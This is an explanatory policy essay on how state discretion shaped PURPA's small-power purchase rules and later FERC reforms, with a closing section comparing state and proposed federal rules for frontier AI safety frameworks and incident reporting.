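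Connecticut had a strongly worded state law in favour of cogeneration and small power producers, but it was far behind its New England neighbours in building such plants. The state commission acknowledged this in December 1985, when it could identify only one operating plant with an approved long-term contract and a few waste-burning plants due to open within several years. It then wrote standard contracts for the state's two investor-owned utilities, with terms of 10, 20 or 30 years. It based avoided capacity cost on a "proxy plant", meaning the power station the utility would have built if it had not signed the contract. It based avoided energy cost on the running cost of the utility's most expensive generator instead of an average.

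Levelised prices are higher than avoided cost in the early years and lower later, so a plant that closes early keeps the overpayment. To protect customers, Connecticut also required producers that wanted these prices to post security, normally 10% of the avoided-cost payments for renewable and waste-burning plants and 20% for others. The new terms attracted plenty of interest, and by the late 1980s developers were offering Connecticut more power than it needed.

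Connecticut went from shortage to surplus without any change in its winds, rivers or factories, which suggests that the contract terms mattered. But fuel prices and the national market were also changing in those years, and one state's history is not enough to separate these causes.

### Did clearer rules attract more producers?

Russo, a management scholar at the University of Oregon, looked for the effect of state rules in data from 1980 to 1992. He counted 2,207 new independent producers in FERC's register of qualifying facilities, dating each from the year it notified FERC of its first project. In 1994 he surveyed the commissions of 46 states, asking when, if ever, they had formally defined avoided cost and approved standard contracts. His sample was the 35 states that gave usable answers.

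His statistical model, a negative binomial regression, is designed for counts that are more uneven than chance alone would make them. In simplified form:

log(expected new producers in a state and year) = state constant + (b × state rule) + other factors

If b is 0.765, the rule multiplies the expected number of new producers by e^0.765, or about 2.1. The state constant accounts for lasting differences between states, such as a windy coast or a large chemical industry, so the estimate depends on what happened within a state when its rules changed. The other factors included population, fuel costs, federal tax credits, interest rates, economic growth and the previous year's count of new producers. Russo ran the model separately for cogeneration and for "alternative energy", which covered wind, solar, hydroelectric, geothermal, biomass and waste-burning plants.

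The table converts his coefficients into multipliers, with ranges where he tried several versions of the model. The multipliers in the first three rows are relative to a state that had neither rule.

| Factor | Alternative energy producers | Cogeneration producers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided cost formally defined, no standard contract | 2.1–2.3 times as many | 2.5–2.7 times |
| Both a definition and a standard contract | 2.1–2.3 times | 1.6–1.7 times |
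| Standard contract only | 1.8–1.9 times, not statistically significant | 1.1–1.4 times, not statistically significant |
| Statewide association of small producers | 2.0–2.1 times | 1.5–1.7 times |
| Federal tax credit for alternative energy | 1.9–2.2 times | No significant effect |
| Fuel cost higher by $1 per million British thermal units | About 1.2 times | 1.4–1.5 times |

A formal definition of avoided cost was thus associated with roughly twice as many new alternative energy producers, a difference about as large as the effect of the federal tax credit. The estimates are imprecise. For the lowest figure in the first row, 2.1, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.8.

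Arkansas and Florida show why the definition of avoided cost might matter so much. The Arkansas commission never formally defined the term. It adopted general federal wording about the variable costs of producing electricity and expected many producers to negotiate their own price. A utility could then claim a low figure in many ways, such as choosing which fuel supplier's price to use or exaggerating the hours in which it had bought discounted power. Once the producer had built its plant, it had no other buyer. Florida's commission left utilities much less to argue about. It defined avoided energy cost as the utility's incremental cost in each hour, stated how to treat discounted trades between utilities, and added worked examples and graphs.

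Russo concluded that standard contracts had no effect. His data are too imprecise to confirm this for states that had only a standard contract, because the estimate for alternative energy ranges from a third as many new producers to almost ten times as many. The better evidence for his conclusion is that states with both a standard contract and a definition did no better than states with only a definition. He suspected that the wording of the contracts varied so much that some of them gave producers little protection. The earlier of two force majeure clauses that PG&E used in the early 1980s excused either side for almost any unforeseeable event. The later one, which the California commission approved, listed examples and excluded ordinary breakdowns.

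Relations between commissions and utilities may also have mattered. Russo used ratings by Value Line, an investment service, of how favourable each state's regulation was to utilities. States with above-average ratings had roughly 35 to 45% fewer new producers than states with average ones, but this result was statistically weak. Relations were bad in Idaho, where the commission complained in 1981 of the utilities' "invariable hostility" to its PURPA proposals and later called the head of Idaho Power an "outlaw". Across Russo's sample, states where utilities and regulators got on badly attracted no more producers than average.

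The study has several weaknesses as a test of state policy. Russo counted notices to FERC because FERC had no figures on which plants were operating, and many proposed plants never opened. At the start of 1986, for example, only one of the 22 qualifying projects before California's Energy Commission had its siting certificate. The dates of the state rules came from officials' memories of events up to 15 years earlier. Russo measured whether a state had defined avoided cost, but not how high the resulting price was. The study is therefore evidence for clear rules more than for generous ones, though the effect of fuel costs suggests that producers cared about the price too.

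It is harder to tell whether the rules caused the growth in producers. The state constants account for lasting advantages, such as more wind or heavy industry, that might have gone along with friendlier rules. But a commission might also have defined avoided cost because developers had begun to arrive, which the constants do not account for. Russo reduced this problem by comparing each year's new producers with the previous year's rules. He also tested whether a growing industry led producers to form associations and found no sign that it did, but he reported no similar test for the definition of avoided cost.

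Timing also complicates the estimate, because the model had no separate constant for each year and more states adopted definitions as the national industry was growing. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld FERC's full avoided-cost rule, which removed a legal risk for producers everywhere and prompted state commissions to act. Some of the apparent effect of state definitions may come from that decision. Given Russo's results and the histories of individual states, clear rules probably had a modest effect, but the estimate that they doubled the number of producers is less certain.

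### Solar and wind in the 2010s

PURPA became important again in some states when wind and solar power became cheap. Between 2008 and 2017 the United States added more than 103 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity, including 14 GW from small power producers with qualifying status, according to EIA's *PURPA-qualifying capacity increases, but it's still a small portion of added renewables* (2018). Qualifying facilities, which were spread very unevenly across the states, accounted for 31% of the new solar capacity, 5% of the new onshore wind, and 6% of new generating capacity of all kinds.

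| State | Qualifying capacity, 2008–2017 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 2.9 GW, all solar | Only 0.4 GW of the state's large solar plants did not qualify |
| California | 1.5 GW of renewables other than hydropower | 13.5 GW of other renewables |
| Texas | 0.8 GW, mostly wind | Nearly 19 GW of other renewables |
| Utah | Over 0.8 GW of solar | Most of it opened in the last three years |
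| Idaho | 0.7 GW of wind | Qualifying facilities made up over half of all new capacity |
| Georgia | Nearly 0.4 GW of solar | The state had no target for renewable power |

California and Texas had led the country in the 1980s, but by this time most of their new wind and solar plants did not depend on PURPA. One reason is that a 2005 amendment released many utilities from the duty to buy where producers had access to competitive wholesale markets. The Southeast and much of the Northwest had no such markets, so small producers there still needed the local utility as their customer. A low figure in the table can therefore reflect better options for producers rather than an obstructive state commission.

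North Carolina's standard terms were unusually favorable to solar developers. Until 2017, a plant of up to 5 MW could get a 15-year contract at a published price. As the cost of solar panels fell below the utilities' avoided cost, thousands of megawatts of small projects became profitable on those terms. In 2017 the legislature cut the size limit for new standard contracts to 1 MW and the term to ten years, and moved much of the later growth to competitive bidding.

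Idaho cut back its terms more sharply. After the dispute that led to FERC's lawsuit, wind and solar plants above 100 kilowatts had to accept an individually calculated price. In 2015 the commission also shortened their contracts from twenty years to two. At any given price, this cut the revenue a developer could show a bank by 90%. Few lenders would finance a new plant on a two-year contract, so Idaho could discourage new plants without refusing to buy their power.

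Montana shortened its contracts too. In 2016, the state's main utility asked to cut the standard solar price by more than half, and in 2017 the commission reduced the maximum contract term from 25 years to 15.

Some of these cuts were probably justified. Natural gas had become cheaper, so avoided cost had fallen in many places, and a lower price can be a more accurate estimate of it. Commissions also had good reason to remember what California and New York had paid for long contracts based on old forecasts. Contract length, unlike price, does not estimate what the utility saves. A two-year term protects customers from forecasting errors by transferring the entire risk to the developer, including the risk that the price will be too low. A commission worried about errors could also update its prices more often for new contracts or limit how much capacity it accepts at each price. However, the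 Ninth Circuit's 2019 ruling against California's capped programme shows that a limit on total purchases can violate PURPA.

### What became of the standards that states only had to consider

Title I of PURPA is harder to judge by its results, because states could reject its standards. Congress has added to the original 1978 list several times, including standards in 2005 on smart meters and net metering, which credits customers with solar panels for the power they send back to the grid. In 2021 it added standards on electric-vehicle charging.

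Many states gradually reformed their retail prices along the lines of the original list, but the duty to consider probably had little to do with it. Electricity costs had been rising quickly since 1973 and customers were protesting about their bills, so commissions already had strong reasons to rethink how they charged for power. A count of the states that adopted a standard would include those that would have adopted it anyway. To find the effect of Title I, a researcher would need to identify commissions that had no plans for a reform and changed their minds because of what they heard at the required hearing.

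## Did PURPA fail, and was state discretion the cause?

PURPA brought a large amount of independent power onto the grid, but customers in some states overpaid for it, and a producer's terms depended heavily on the state where it built. State discretion was the main cause of the unequal terms and one of several causes of the overpayment.

People who call PURPA a failure may mean any of four things, and the evidence is different for each.

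| Test | PURPA failed if | Result | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Utilities still bought little independent power | Passed nationally, after a slow start | Lawsuits explain part of the slow start |
| Price | Customers paid more than avoided cost | Failed for many contracts of the 1980s, at an uncertain national cost | Falling fuel prices, combined with long fixed-price contracts |
| Access | Similar plants got very different terms for reasons unrelated to avoided cost | Failed | State discretion |
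| Correction | Regulators left errors in place for many years | Mostly failed | FERC and the states |

### How much independent power utilities bought

*Renewable Resource Electricity in the Changing Regulatory Environment*, by the government economist Zucchet, reports that utilities' annual electricity purchases from non-utility producers rose from about 1 billion kilowatt-hours in 1978 to 26 billion in 1985, 116 billion in 1990 and 189 billion in 1993. The 1993 purchases were roughly 6% of the total national supply, which the paper's figures for renewable power imply was about 3,160 billion kilowatt-hours.

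The 189 billion is an upper limit on what utilities bought from qualifying facilities, because it includes power from independent producers without that status. Qualifying facilities probably supplied most of that power, because until 1992 Congress had not created a category of wholesale producers that could avoid the federal law on utility holding companies without meeting PURPA's limits on size and technology. In *PURPA*, a 1995 article defending the Act, the federal appeals judge Cudahy put PURPA plants at more than 5% of the country's generating capacity.

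Some of this power came from factories older than the Act and would have reached the grid anyway, but a rise this large is hard to explain without a law that made utilities buy the power. Zucchet thought much of the renewable capacity would not have existed without PURPA.

The mix of plants was less impressive. According to Cudahy, cogeneration had grown almost three times as much as small renewable plants, and most of it burned natural gas. He found this ironic, since Congress had wanted the country to depend less on oil and gas. Cogeneration did serve PURPA's aim of using fuel more efficiently, because it takes less fuel than producing heat and power separately. PURPA succeeded nationally on quantity, but it did less for renewable power than the total suggests.

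### Did lawsuits hold PURPA back?

Courts left PURPA's future in doubt for more than two years. In February 1981 a federal judge in Mississippi declared section 210 unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court did not reverse him until 1982. That year the D.C. Circuit struck down two of FERC's most important rules, which required utilities to pay the full avoided-cost price and to connect plants to the grid.

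The D.C. Circuit accepted that full avoided cost might be the right price, but it held that FERC had not justified giving producers all the savings in every case. It wanted FERC to consider more carefully whether to pay a percentage of avoided cost instead. FERC could set the percentage itself or let each state choose one within a federal range. Letting states choose would have added another way for them to differ.

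The Supreme Court restored both rules without dissent on 16 May 1983, in *American Paper Institute, Inc. v. American Electric Power Service Corp.* The justices acknowledged that setting rates at full avoided cost gave customers no direct savings. They held that FERC could reasonably put the incentive for producers first, because customers and the country would benefit from reduced use of scarce fuel.

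The uncertainty probably delayed some projects, since lenders could not know whether a plant would receive full avoided cost or only part of it. Congress also waited while the case was pending, and two bills that would have written full avoided cost into the statute died in committee in 1982, according to the energy bar's *Report of the Committee on Cogeneration and Small Power Production Facilities* for 1983.

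Purchases stayed at about 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year until 1981 and had reached only 13 billion by 1983. But planning and building a power station takes years, so the early totals would have been low even without the lawsuits. Some states also went ahead despite the lawsuits. New York's commission, for example, adopted full avoided cost in May 1982, after the D.C. Circuit had rejected FERC's rule.

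The lawsuits cannot explain the later problems. California began offering its generous long-term contract almost four months after the Supreme Court settled the matter. Every state also faced the same doubt about the federal rules, so that doubt cannot explain why states later adopted very different terms.

### The $38 billion estimate

In June 1995 the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, estimated PURPA's excess cost to consumers at $38 billion. The estimate appeared in a petition asking FERC to change its PURPA rules, while many utilities were campaigning for Congress to repeal section 210. The utilities argued that they did not need the power, and that when they did, it cost too much. They also had a commercial interest, because qualifying facilities competed with their own power stations.

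Cudahy reports the total but not the method behind it, so it is worth checking what the figure would require. Zucchet wrote that many California contracts from the mid-1980s paid 6 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, while avoided cost in 1995 was 3 to 4 cents. Suppose that utilities were overpaying by 3 cents on half of the power they bought from other producers in 1993:

189 billion kWh × 0.5 × $0.03 = about $2.8 billion a year

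At that rate it would take more than 13 years to reach $38 billion. If they were overpaying by 3 cents on all of it, it would take almost seven years. A total in the tens of billions is possible, but only if the overpayment was widespread and lasted a long time. Zucchet's evidence gives some reason to doubt that it was so widespread. He expected most of California's qualifying facilities to lose their high prices within a few years as ten-year contracts expired, and he thought far fewer producers in other states were in this position.

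The choice of comparison matters even more, because comparing old contracts with 1995 market prices mixes two ways a price can exceed avoided cost. The price may have been too high on the best evidence available when the parties signed, or it may have been a fair estimate that turned out to be too high. PURPA forbids FERC from requiring the first, but FERC's 1980 rules expressly allowed the second by letting producers lock in a price based on a forecast.

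Utilities made the same mistaken forecasts when they planned their own power stations. Cudahy cites a finding that the Edison Electric Institute overestimated electricity demand by more than 100% in every year from 1973 to 1982. Without PURPA, some utilities would probably have relied on such forecasts to build more plants of their own, at their customers' expense. A comparison with market prices leaves out this avoided spending, but a fair estimate of PURPA's excess cost would subtract it.

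The $38 billion figure is best treated as the utilities' claim in a dispute. The evidence of overpayment is stronger for particular states. New York's 6-cent minimum could exceed avoided cost from the day a producer signed, and California paid for more capacity than its utilities needed. PURPA fails the price test for contracts like these, whatever the national total was.

### What caused the overpayment?

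For any contract with a fixed price, the customers' loss in a given year is:

loss = (contract price − actual avoided cost) × energy bought at the contract price

At around the same time, falling fuel prices reduced actual avoided cost for many contracts. Several forecasters, including the EIA, had expected natural gas prices to rise substantially through the 1980s and into the 1990s, but gas became cheaper and most regions had spare generating capacity.

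Customers in some states lost much more than customers elsewhere, largely because their utilities had bought more power at fixed prices, or for longer. Fuel prices cannot explain this difference. They determined the gap between the fixed price and avoided cost, but state commissions decided how long customers had to pay it. If a 20 MW plant produces 87,600 megawatt-hours a year at a fixed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, and avoided cost falls to $35, customers lose about $3.1 million a year. That comes to $31 million under a ten-year contract and about $6 million under a two-year contract.

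FERC's choice of full avoided cost made the problem somewhat worse by leaving no margin for error. If FERC had set the price at 90% of avoided cost, the plant in this example would have received $63 per megawatt-hour instead of $70. Customers would still have overpaid by $28 instead of $35, only a fifth less. The full-avoided-cost rule applied in every state, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

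FERC's decision to let producers fix their prices in advance mattered more. A state could choose a short contract or a cautious forecast, but FERC's rules did not let it refuse to fix the energy price. The overpayment had both federal and state causes. FERC gave producers the right to a price based on a forecast, and some states offered that price for many years, to more plants than they needed.

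Zucchet wrote that most state commissions wanted control over their own energy planning, but that not all of them supported prices above avoided cost. Nevada's commission rejected the price for a geothermal plant's power as too high, even though the producer and the utility had agreed to it.

### Unequal terms

Avoided cost varied between utilities, so a difference in price between two states is not by itself a sign of failure. The access test concerns differences that avoided cost cannot justify.

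States applied PURPA differently in many ways. For example, small solar plants in North Carolina could get 15-year contracts, while larger wind and solar plants in Idaho could get only two-year contracts. Texas refused long-term obligations to nearly all wind farms.

Of the causes considered here, only state discretion can explain why the terms differed so much. The lawsuits, the full-price rule and the fall in fuel prices affected the whole country. Local conditions such as wind, sunshine and heavy industry help explain how many plants each state had, but not why one commission offered a contract seven times as long as another's. FERC shares responsibility because it could have set a minimum contract length and did not.

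Congress added a different kind of inequality in 2005. It let FERC end utilities' duty to sign new contracts with producers that had "nondiscriminatory access" to competitive wholesale markets, which meant in practice that they could reach buyers on the same terms as other sellers. By then, regional organisations ran such markets in much of the country.

In 2006, FERC set a 20 MW threshold to avoid examining every plant. It presumed that larger plants had access to the market and that smaller ones did not, but either side could rebut the presumption with evidence. A 50 MW wind farm in one of these regions normally lost its right to a contract with the local utility, while an identical farm elsewhere kept it.

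State regulators had proposed something similar ten years earlier. In July 1995 their national association, NARUC, resolved that the duty to buy should not apply in any state that found that its market for new capacity was competitive or had other procedures that protected the public. It opposed outright repeal unless the market was fully competitive or Congress replaced PURPA with something better. NARUC would have left the finding to each state, but Congress gave it to FERC. As a result, whether the duty to buy ends depends on a single federal test, while the terms of the remaining contracts still depend on the state.

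### How quickly regulators corrected mistakes

The states also varied in how quickly they changed course. California suspended its long-term offer after 19 months, while New York took 12 years to repeal its minimum price for new contracts.

FERC rarely intervened in how states calculated prices until 1995, when it rejected a California plan. The state commission had set a benchmark price for new capacity and let only qualifying facilities bid against it. It reserved about half the capacity for renewable plants and adjusted the bids to reflect environmental damage. The utilities complained that they would have to buy unneeded power at inflated prices. FERC agreed that the method was unlawful, because a state estimating avoided cost must consider every source that could sell to the utility. The decision effectively cancelled 1,500 MW of new capacity, including almost 600 MW of renewables.

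California's commission objected that FERC should not interfere with a state's energy planning. FERC replied that states could still favour clean power by other means, such as taxing pollution from coal. The tax would count towards avoided cost because the utility would actually have to pay it. FERC commissioner William Massey said FERC had moved from "hands off" to "hands on" in its approach to state decisions.

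FERC still refused to reopen signed contracts unless someone had challenged the price at the time. This left customers paying prices based on old forecasts. But if FERC had cancelled contracts whenever fuel became cheaper, lenders would have had little reason to trust a fixed price in any state.

FERC took much longer to correct its own rules. It assumed in 1980 that errors in long contracts would balance out, and it kept that assumption until 2020, when it concluded in Order 872, *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements Implementation Issues*, that some fixed prices had been well above avoided cost.

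### Order 872

FERC's main remedy for overpayment was to give the states more freedom. It let them combine a fixed capacity price with an energy price that varies with avoided cost, and argued that contracts elsewhere in the electricity industry commonly worked this way.

The change can greatly reduce the guaranteed revenue a developer can show a bank. In the earlier example, a 20 MW plant with both prices fixed for twenty years could show about $105 million. If only the $20 capacity price is fixed, the guaranteed amount is about $35 million (87,600 × $20 × 20). If the utility doesn't need new capacity, the contract may guarantee no revenue. The plant will probably still earn money from its energy, but the owner bears the risk that fuel prices will fall.

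Order 872 made several other changes:

- **Market prices.** In regions with organised markets, a state may presume that the local market price equals the avoided cost of energy. This price reflects the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at a particular place and time, so the state can use an observed figure instead of a forecast. A producer can try to prove that the presumption is wrong.
- **Access to markets.** FERC lowered the 20 MW line to 5 MW for renewable plants. It had considered 1 MW, but commenters persuaded it that the smallest plants had more trouble reaching the market.
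- **Split projects.** Under the 1980 rules, plants more than a mile apart always counted as separate, and some developers spaced their projects just over a mile apart to stay under PURPA's 80 MW limit. Now a utility or state commission can argue that plants with the same or affiliated owners are really at one site if they are less than ten miles apart.
- **Legally enforceable obligations.** FERC set clearer conditions for when a utility becomes bound to buy. For example, a developer must have applied for all the permits it needs, but it does not have to have obtained them.

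The rule on enforceable obligations limited state discretion in an area where vague federal wording had led to years of litigation, while the rules on energy prices expanded that discretion. FERC evidently thought that its requirement to offer fixed energy prices had contributed to the overpayment, and that states could set more accurate prices without it.

Renewable energy and environmental groups argued that Order 872 gave states far too much discretion and discouraged small plants, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). Richard Glick, a FERC commissioner who dissented in part, wrote that the new rules "gutted" PURPA. A representative of the Solar Energy Industries Association told Utility Dive that PURPA was one of the most important tools for increasing competition in areas dominated by monopoly utilities. The Edison Electric Institute and other utility groups joined the lawsuit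 over the order on FERC's side.

The two sides were worried about different errors. A floating price protects customers from paying too much under an old forecast, which was the main problem in California and New York in the 1980s. It doesn't help a developer whose state sets the price too low or the contract too short to finance a plant, and it can make financing harder.

### Order 872 in the courts

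In *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the solar association and several environmental groups argued that FERC could not weaken its rules because Congress had told it to "encourage" small producers. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. It pointed out that the statute tells FERC to write the rules it "determines necessary" to encourage these producers and to revise them from time to time, so FERC did not have to make each new set of rules more generous than the last.

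The court did find that FERC had broken environmental law by failing to assess the order's effects. It left the order in force during the assessment because suspending it would have been too disruptive.

The Ninth Circuit had relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Order 872, which contains FERC's revised rules, would probably survive under this approach. One of the three Ninth Circuit judges had already rejected *Chevron* and would have upheld the order on PURPA's wording alone.

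FERC has since won another PURPA case without *Chevron* deference. In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld its approval of a Montana solar plant with batteries. Utilities had objected that the panels could generate up to 160 MW of direct current, twice PURPA's limit, according to ELR's case summary, *Solar Energy Industries Ass'n v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025). *DC Circuit Charts Path On FERC Orders In Loper Bright Era* (Bartholomew, Shkuta and McCarthy, 2025) notes that this was the first time the court had applied *Loper Bright* to a FERC order. This time FERC's interpretation benefited the producer.

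FERC's staff published the missing environmental assessment in September 2025. They compared the growth of wind and solar plants before and after Order 872, using data from 2014 to 2023. They estimated that the order had not reduced solar capacity with qualifying status but might have reduced wind capacity by up to 6,216 MW through 2026, according to Steptoe's *FERC Staff's Environmental Assessment*. The staff thought the wind figure might be too high, partly because solar power had become cheaper over the same period.

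This national trend is weak evidence about state discretion, because the pandemic, new federal subsidies and state targets for renewable power also affected construction in those years, and each state could decide whether to use its new options. Comparing states that adopted floating energy prices with similar states that kept fixed ones would reveal more. FERC's *Docket No. RM19-15-002* (2025), the notice announcing the assessment, calls the order's effects on qualifying facilities "speculative and impossible to accurately quantify". In March 2026 FERC concluded that the order had no significant environmental effect and left it unchanged, according to its *Summaries March 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026).

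FERC set no minimum contract length in Order 872. NewSun Energy, a developer that had joined the Ninth Circuit case, argued that FERC should have set one, but the judges refused to consider the argument because none of the parties that brought the case had raised it. A state can therefore still offer contracts too short to finance a new plant, and it can now let the energy price float as well.

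## What AI reporting rules exist or are proposed, and what do they leave to the states?

The United States came closest to a national compute-reporting rule in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Under the order, companies had to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Neither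 the order nor the proposed rule gave the states any part in collecting the reports.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI. All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has two tiers. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

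The second tier covers large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish a safety framework, which Brookings calls the law's core requirement, explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Only California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require an independent audit.

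New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for these companies and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

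Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time as New York's law. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called this the first such requirement in any state.

The differences are small so far. If a developer discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen a model's weights, its report is due in New York by 4 March and in California by 16 March. A company can satisfy both states by meeting the earlier deadline, as long as the states agree on what counts as an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, suggests that the rules are similar because the most demanding bills failed and the ones that passed mostly required what the industry was already doing.

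SB 53 uses training compute to decide which companies it covers but, unlike the Biden order, it doesn't require them to report the figure. A developer that believes it is below 10^26 operations has no duty under SB 53 to tell California how much compute it used, so the state would need another source of information to find out if the developer was wrong.

### SB 53 in its first year

It is too early to judge SB 53 by its results. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 1 January 2027. Anyone can read a developer's published framework and compare it with what the company does, but only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

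Some basic questions about the law were still open in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists choices California faces as implementation begins, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. It also urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Until the state settles how detailed a framework must be, its attorney general would struggle to prove that a vague one is unlawful.

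SB 53 was partly meant to produce evidence for later laws. Ziosi describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Because the law doesn't require audits, much of the checking depends on state staff.

California gave this work to an agency better known for coordinating the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The agency has begun to bring in specialists, including one person who co-wrote the Carnegie report. Another co-author has moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Three career moves are weak evidence, but they suggest that the state is recruiting from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees. New York chose a department that already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff have more experience examining companies,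 though not necessarily AI models.

### The federal proposals

Congress has considered several proposals to replace or add to state AI rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft came soon after Illinois's legislature passed its frontier bill. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan published a revised version in November.

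That month Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer also published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a much broader bill, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), which also covers chatbots, copyright and children's online safety.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who receives reports | Who verifies | Who enforces | Effect on state law |
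|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Congress sets the main duties; a Commerce Department centre licenses verifiers | The same centre, and state attorneys general who opt in | Licensed private organisations | Federal and state attorneys general | Preempts laws aimed at AI model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | The under secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | Private auditors, and licensed organisations for the largest developers | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | Preempts state rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
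| FRONTIER Act, revised (November 2026) | A new Commerce Department regulator | Federal regulator | Evaluations set up by the regulator | Federal government, which could also block dangerous models | Federal floor |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | A new Commerce Department regulator | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | An outside reviewer | Civil penalties, with an emergency power to stop dangerous models | Federal floor |
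| Blackburn's bill | Federal Trade Commission for chatbots; Labor Department for reports on jobs | Labor Department, for reports on jobs | A federal evaluation programme for advanced AI | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general for chatbots | Contains a general preemption section |

The centre in the first row is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, let it charge fees, and allow it to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The authorisation only sets a maximum, and Congress would still have to provide the money.

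Blackburn's bill is the least like a frontier reporting rule. Under its clearest reporting duty, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many jobs they had cut, created or left unfilled because of AI. The department "or any other person" with reason to believe a company had broken this rule could sue the company for up to $1 million per violation. A state attorney general could enforce the bill's separate chatbot duties on behalf of the state's residents.

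The bill also includes an evaluation programme for advanced AI. According to Biometric Update, a Senate Republican framework from March 2026 would put a programme with the same name in the Energy Department to study risks such as loss of control and misuse by foreign adversaries.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer's duties would depend on its size tier and would include the duties of every tier above it in the table.

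| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, commission an annual audit, and normally summarise risks from internal use every three months |
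| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its risk controls at least every six months |

The spending test would cover companies that the state laws do not. A start-up that had trained a frontier model, spent $1.5 billion and earned $60 million over three years would be too small for California's upper tier, which applies only to companies that earn more than $500 million in a year. The FRONTIER Act would require the start-up to publish a framework and pay for an audit.

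Much of the bill resembles the state laws. California also requires regular summaries of risk from internal use, New York requires registration and sets the same 72-hour deadline, and Illinois requires the annual audit. The June draft used California's 15-day deadline, and the sponsors switched to New York's within two months. FERC had hoped for similar borrowing from state experiments under PURPA.

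The bill does not require any developer to report its training compute. The under secretary could ask for the figure in incident reports, or in the reports that very large developers file after an assessment, because the bill allows regulations to add to the contents of both. The under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

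Developers would send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to the under secretary, and a state attorney general could opt in to receive them too. States would not collect reports themselves, write rules about their contents or license the verifiers.

State attorneys general would sometimes know less than federal officials. The under secretary and the US attorney general could demand a verifier's unredacted assessment and the material behind it. A state attorney general who had opted in could ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad, and the under secretary would decide.

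The arrangement is weak on confidentiality. The bill exempts verifiers' assessments from the federal Freedom of Information Act but does not mention state public-records laws. The under secretary could write rules for sending reports to the states securely, but those rules might not determine what a state must later release. A developer worried about trade secrets would have reason to care which states had opted in.

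The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that reports an incident on the twentieth day instead of the third would be 17 days late and could owe up to $17 million. California could recover at most $1 million for a single violation of its own law.

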